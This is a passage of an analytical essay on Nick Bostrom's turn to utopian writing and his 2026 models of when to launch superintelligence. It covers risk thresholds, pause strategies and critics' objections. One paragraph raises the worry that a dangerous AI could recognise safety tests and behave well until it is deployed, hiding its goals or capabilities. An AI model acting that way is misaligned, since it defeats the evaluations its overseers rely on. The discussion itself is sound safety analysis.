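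The same dates count against a more political explanation. The blog post *Book review* (2024) presumes that Bostrom wrote about his hopes in order to reduce the risk that fear of AI leads to a ban. He had that worry by late 2023, but he told UnHerd it was only about a year old. Losing his institute did not prompt his turn to utopia either, because Oxford closed it a few weeks after the book came out.

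Shorter timelines may also have made the subject more practical. Bostrom told Greenberg that AI timelines looked "fairly short" and that a solved world might come "perhaps not long after" the arrival of advanced machine intelligence. In that case, somebody in an AI company or a government might soon have to decide what kind of future to aim for, and he hoped they would read the book first. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, Cave (2026) similarly argues that averting disaster is not enough and that we also need to decide what transformations we want.

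But Bostrom told Greenberg that "most of our time" should still go to making sure we get there, and that somebody should probably think about what comes afterwards. He had also put the pitfalls first in 2015, but he now thought the question of what comes afterwards deserved a book, and that he was the one to write it.

*Deep Utopia* doesn't contain the blueprint that Bostrom had thought impossible in 2015. He told Greenberg that the book "isn't trying to sell utopia" and has no thesis of the usual kind. It takes the form of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, and a dean cuts off the last one before he can reveal the meaning of life. Davis observes that Bostrom evokes the feeling of utopia without describing its details, and Alexander complains that none of the book's stories seems to take place in utopia. Bostrom also writes that we should look for the best trajectory rather than the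 best final state, which is a reason not to draw up a blueprint.

He explained to Greenberg why such designs tend to fail. Today's world would clearly be better without childhood leukaemia. But if you keep adding improvements, you eventually reach a place where hardly anyone would want to live, much as repeated plastic surgery can spoil a face that one small operation would have improved.

### The earlier hopes

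The hopeful side of Bostrom's work is much older than *Deep Utopia*. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon eats thousands of people every day while the king, the people and a body of "dragonologists" work out what to do. The dragon stands for ageing, and the moral is that people have grown too used to a horror they could fight. *Letter from Utopia* (2008), an essay that shares its title with Fitch's interview, is a message to a present-day human from a possible future self. The forum post *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft* sums it up as "The future could be very big and very wonderful."

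*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) makes an academic case that some posthuman ways of living would be extremely worthwhile and that it could be good for human beings to become posthuman, according to Bostrom's summary on his homepage. He was still talking like this in the year of the New Yorker profile, when he told The Register that his outlook began with "a real fascination with all the cool stuff that technology can do" (*Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*, 2015).

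*Deep Utopia* is in one way less cheerful than these writings. Bostrom was recommending a posthuman future in 2008, but in the 2024 book he supposed that we had reached it and looked for what we might have lost. He told Greenberg that he was "ultimately optimistic" about life in a post-instrumental world, but that we might have to give up or rethink some of our values to live well there.

Bostrom has also described his temperament in similar terms for years. In IAI's *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, a 2019 interview, he resisted choosing between optimism and pessimism and said "You could put me down as a frightened optimist". By 2025 the label had become "fretful optimist", which Al-Sibai quotes without saying where Bostrom used it. In the same article, Bostrom hopes that people will one day "shudder in horror" at the lives we lived in 2025.

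Bostrom had used the word "fretful" before, in his fable of the sparrows and the owl, where the sparrow who warns the others has "a fretful temperament". So although the word is milder than "frightened", it doesn't necessarily mean that some of the fear had gone.

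## How fast does he now think superintelligence should be built?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumed that superintelligence had arrived safely. Early in 2026 he considered how much risk people should take to get it and how long they should wait for it to become safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) concludes that people alive today would often do best to accept considerable risk. He argues that they should move quickly until the technology exists, then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

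The paper takes only the person-affecting view, so it doesn't fully answer how fast superintelligence should be built. Bostrom hasn't published a matching analysis that includes future generations.

### Superintelligence now or never

Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some opponents of AI development use. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom responds to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by adding that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

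His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

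(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and therefore when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The general form is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life is twice as good after the launch, the 33 per cent limit rises to 67 per cent.

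The 97 per cent figure means only that launching now beats never launching, and waiting might be better than either. It also assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. Later in the paper Bostrom introduces a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which lowers the limit in this simple comparison from 97 to about 44 per cent.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. When a reader objected to the 97 per cent figure in the comments, he replied that calling such a risk acceptable could be "highly misleading". But he had given his own table of these limits the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", so it is understandable that readers would use the word.

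### How long is it worth waiting?

In the second model, people can choose when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. If r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

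If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 2.68, and t* is 9.4 years, as in Bostrom's table. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of waiting would lower it by roughly two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of the people still alive would die during that year, most of whom would have survived a launch. The two effects roughly cancel out, so this is the best time to launch. The wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of today's population dies before the launch.

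The formula also implies that the risk at which people should launch, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), doesn't depend on how high the risk was to begin with. It depends on how fast safety improves:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | 97% |
| 1% | none | none | 31.4 years | 69% |
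| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model on LessWrong spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour launching superintelligence early. If safety improves very fast, it's worth waiting until the risk is low, but that takes only a year or two. If safety hardly improves, more people die during the wait and the risk barely falls, so people should launch while it is still high. Long waits make sense when safety improves at a rate between these extremes.

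The model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's population. In the model, 2.5 per cent die every year, because Bostrom spreads the deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. With realistic death rates, the best wait in the 50 per cent example would be longer than 9.4 years.

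Some of the results also depend heavily on the assumptions about value. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. With a 3 per cent discount rate, it is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again, and if extra years also matter less to people who already have many, the best wait is 4.4 years. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the waits under the same four sets of assumptions vary much less, from 6.7 to 11.3 years. Bostrom advised readers on LessWrong not to fixate on the exact numbers.

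### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the real system and use it in their work. He supposes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, after which the easier problems run out.

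Under these assumptions, a pause is much more valuable once the system exists than before. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it's also worth speeding up the earlier stage so that people reach the productive period sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In a further version, the system's risk when it is first built is unknown and could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. Launching sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing is then better than setting a fixed date.

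Much depends on how good these tests are. In the model, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80 per cent of the time. But a dangerous system might recognise the test and behave well until it is deployed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises this possibility in *Full speed ahead!*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that everyone in Washington would know if a data centre contained the equivalent of a country of geniuses, and Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or its intelligence. The same reply weakens Bostrom's case for leaving so much of the safety work until the end.

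### What kind of pause?

Bostrom's objections to a pause are mostly about how people would carry it out. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom thought in early 2026 that any such lead was only a few months, so this kind of pause might be too short, judging by his models.

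A government moratorium could last longer, but he worries that an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military. An international ban could close that loophole, but it might become permanent because there would be nowhere left to develop AI. He is more open to limited agreements. For example, if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they neared dangerous systems, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that they had stopped.

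He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A short moratorium might become the permanent ban he had warned about in 2023. He adds that this could happen without anyone intending it, if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

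One LessWrong reader replied that many items on the list describe failed pauses, so they aren't arguments against a successful one. The reader also doubted that enforcement would lead to totalitarianism, since governments already control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian. The first point is correct, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so it doesn't show that trying for a pause would do more harm than good. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

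### Does leaving out future generations decide the result?

Bostrom also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Most of his critics were more concerned that he had left out future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the choice of moral view "trivially overdetermines the answer". He argued that if only existing people count, and only AI can save them from dying, then they should obviously gamble on AI. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

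Another reader tested how much the restriction matters. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for existing people is 8 months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,000 years. By Bostrom's formula, the extra decade cuts the risk of extinction from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

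The model needs only a small change to reflect a purely impersonal view, in which all that matters is whether humanity survives. If other causes carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4, by which time the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. This assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace for nearly four decades, which Bostrom doubts. Still, the result suggests that Habryka is right about how much the moral view matters, although even the impersonal view doesn't favour waiting forever if other dangers keep adding up.

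Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would "all-things-considered endorse" it. He thinks it could be one part of a more complex view, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies. He also pointed out that his earlier papers had taken the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions.

Habryka answered that the earlier papers at least defended their moral assumptions, and that in the new one Bostrom often leaves out the "if" his conclusions depend on. For example, Bostrom ends the paper by stating without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. This criticism seems fair, even though he explains the restriction near the start and the subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". In the copy on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that we would live longer if superintelligence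 came reasonably soon, while the LessWrong copy has only "becomes plausible".

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a different objection, that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had discussed the first wish in the paper, arguing that old people's concern for their grandchildren favours a later launch but young people's concern for their parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He conceded that the second wish would need the analysis he had put off. A person-affecting view that counted everything existing people want could therefore favour more caution than his models do.

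### Is he arguing for a rush?

Häggström believes that Bostrom "comes out mostly in favor of rushing ahead" and calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". In his view, it lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them as the output of a calculation. Häggström notes that in some of Bostrom's cases, people should launch immediately even at a 95 per cent risk of doom.

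Those cases exist, but in the basic model they arise only when safety progress is close to zero, so that waiting would achieve almost nothing. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, the best wait from the same starting point would be more than 15 years. Häggström's argument is stronger for the years before AGI exists, when "swift to harbor" does mean going fast, and sometimes faster than developers otherwise would. Whether the whole strategy amounts to a rush depends on whether anyone actually pauses at the end, which competition could prevent.

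Häggström also objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he expects most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of being killed for the prospect of living to 1,000. Kulveit had made a similar point about the surgery analogy, and Bostrom replied that one can analyse the trade-offs to help a patient decide without saying who should make the decision. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it doesn't fix the problem with the analogy, because whoever launches a superintelligence accepts the risk for everybody and not only for themselves, as a heart patient does.

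Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77 per cent, but the other nine would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Even when everyone benefits, Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

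He accepts that other ways of saving lives would change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now, because most of them could expect to live that long. When readers asked why he hadn't mentioned cryonics, the preservation of bodies after death for later revival, he said there was a decent chance that current methods work, but that hardly anyone signs up. He has signed up himself. In the main models, however, medicine makes no progress without superintelligence, and he never estimates how likely such progress is.

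### An old argument with new numbers

Bostrom had reached the central conclusion 23 years earlier in *Astronomical Waste*, where he wrote that someone with a person-affecting view should "emphasize speed of technological development", because only rapid progress could keep people alive long enough to enjoy its benefits. He argued that it would be unwise to put the chance of this happening in our lifetimes below 1 per cent, and that even a 1 per cent chance of living for perhaps billions of years could be enormously valuable. In *Superintelligence* he again noted that people who care only about those now alive have more reason to hurry, since almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century.

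The 2026 paper adds explicit models, the argument for pausing late, and a detailed account of how pauses go wrong. It also gives the case for speed more emphasis. In the 2003 paper, whose main advice was "Minimize existential risk!", that case was a qualification near the end. The 2026 paper is devoted to it and leaves the impersonal view for later.

Bostrom notes that previous work, including his own, had mostly considered the impersonal view, which left a gap to fill. He gives a more practical reason in his introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong. He had planned to cover both views but put off the impersonal one because the text was getting too long, and he admits that this work "might never get done". He also told a reader that he had seen some "anti-AI advocates" claim or insinuate that building superintelligence would shorten our life expectancy, and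 that he wanted to show this could be false even if the risk was quite high.

Häggström isn't satisfied by this kind of explanation. He holds Bostrom responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones, and says the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. Kulveit predicted that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration, whatever its caveats. Bostrom agreed this was plausible, and said the same of much of his other writing.
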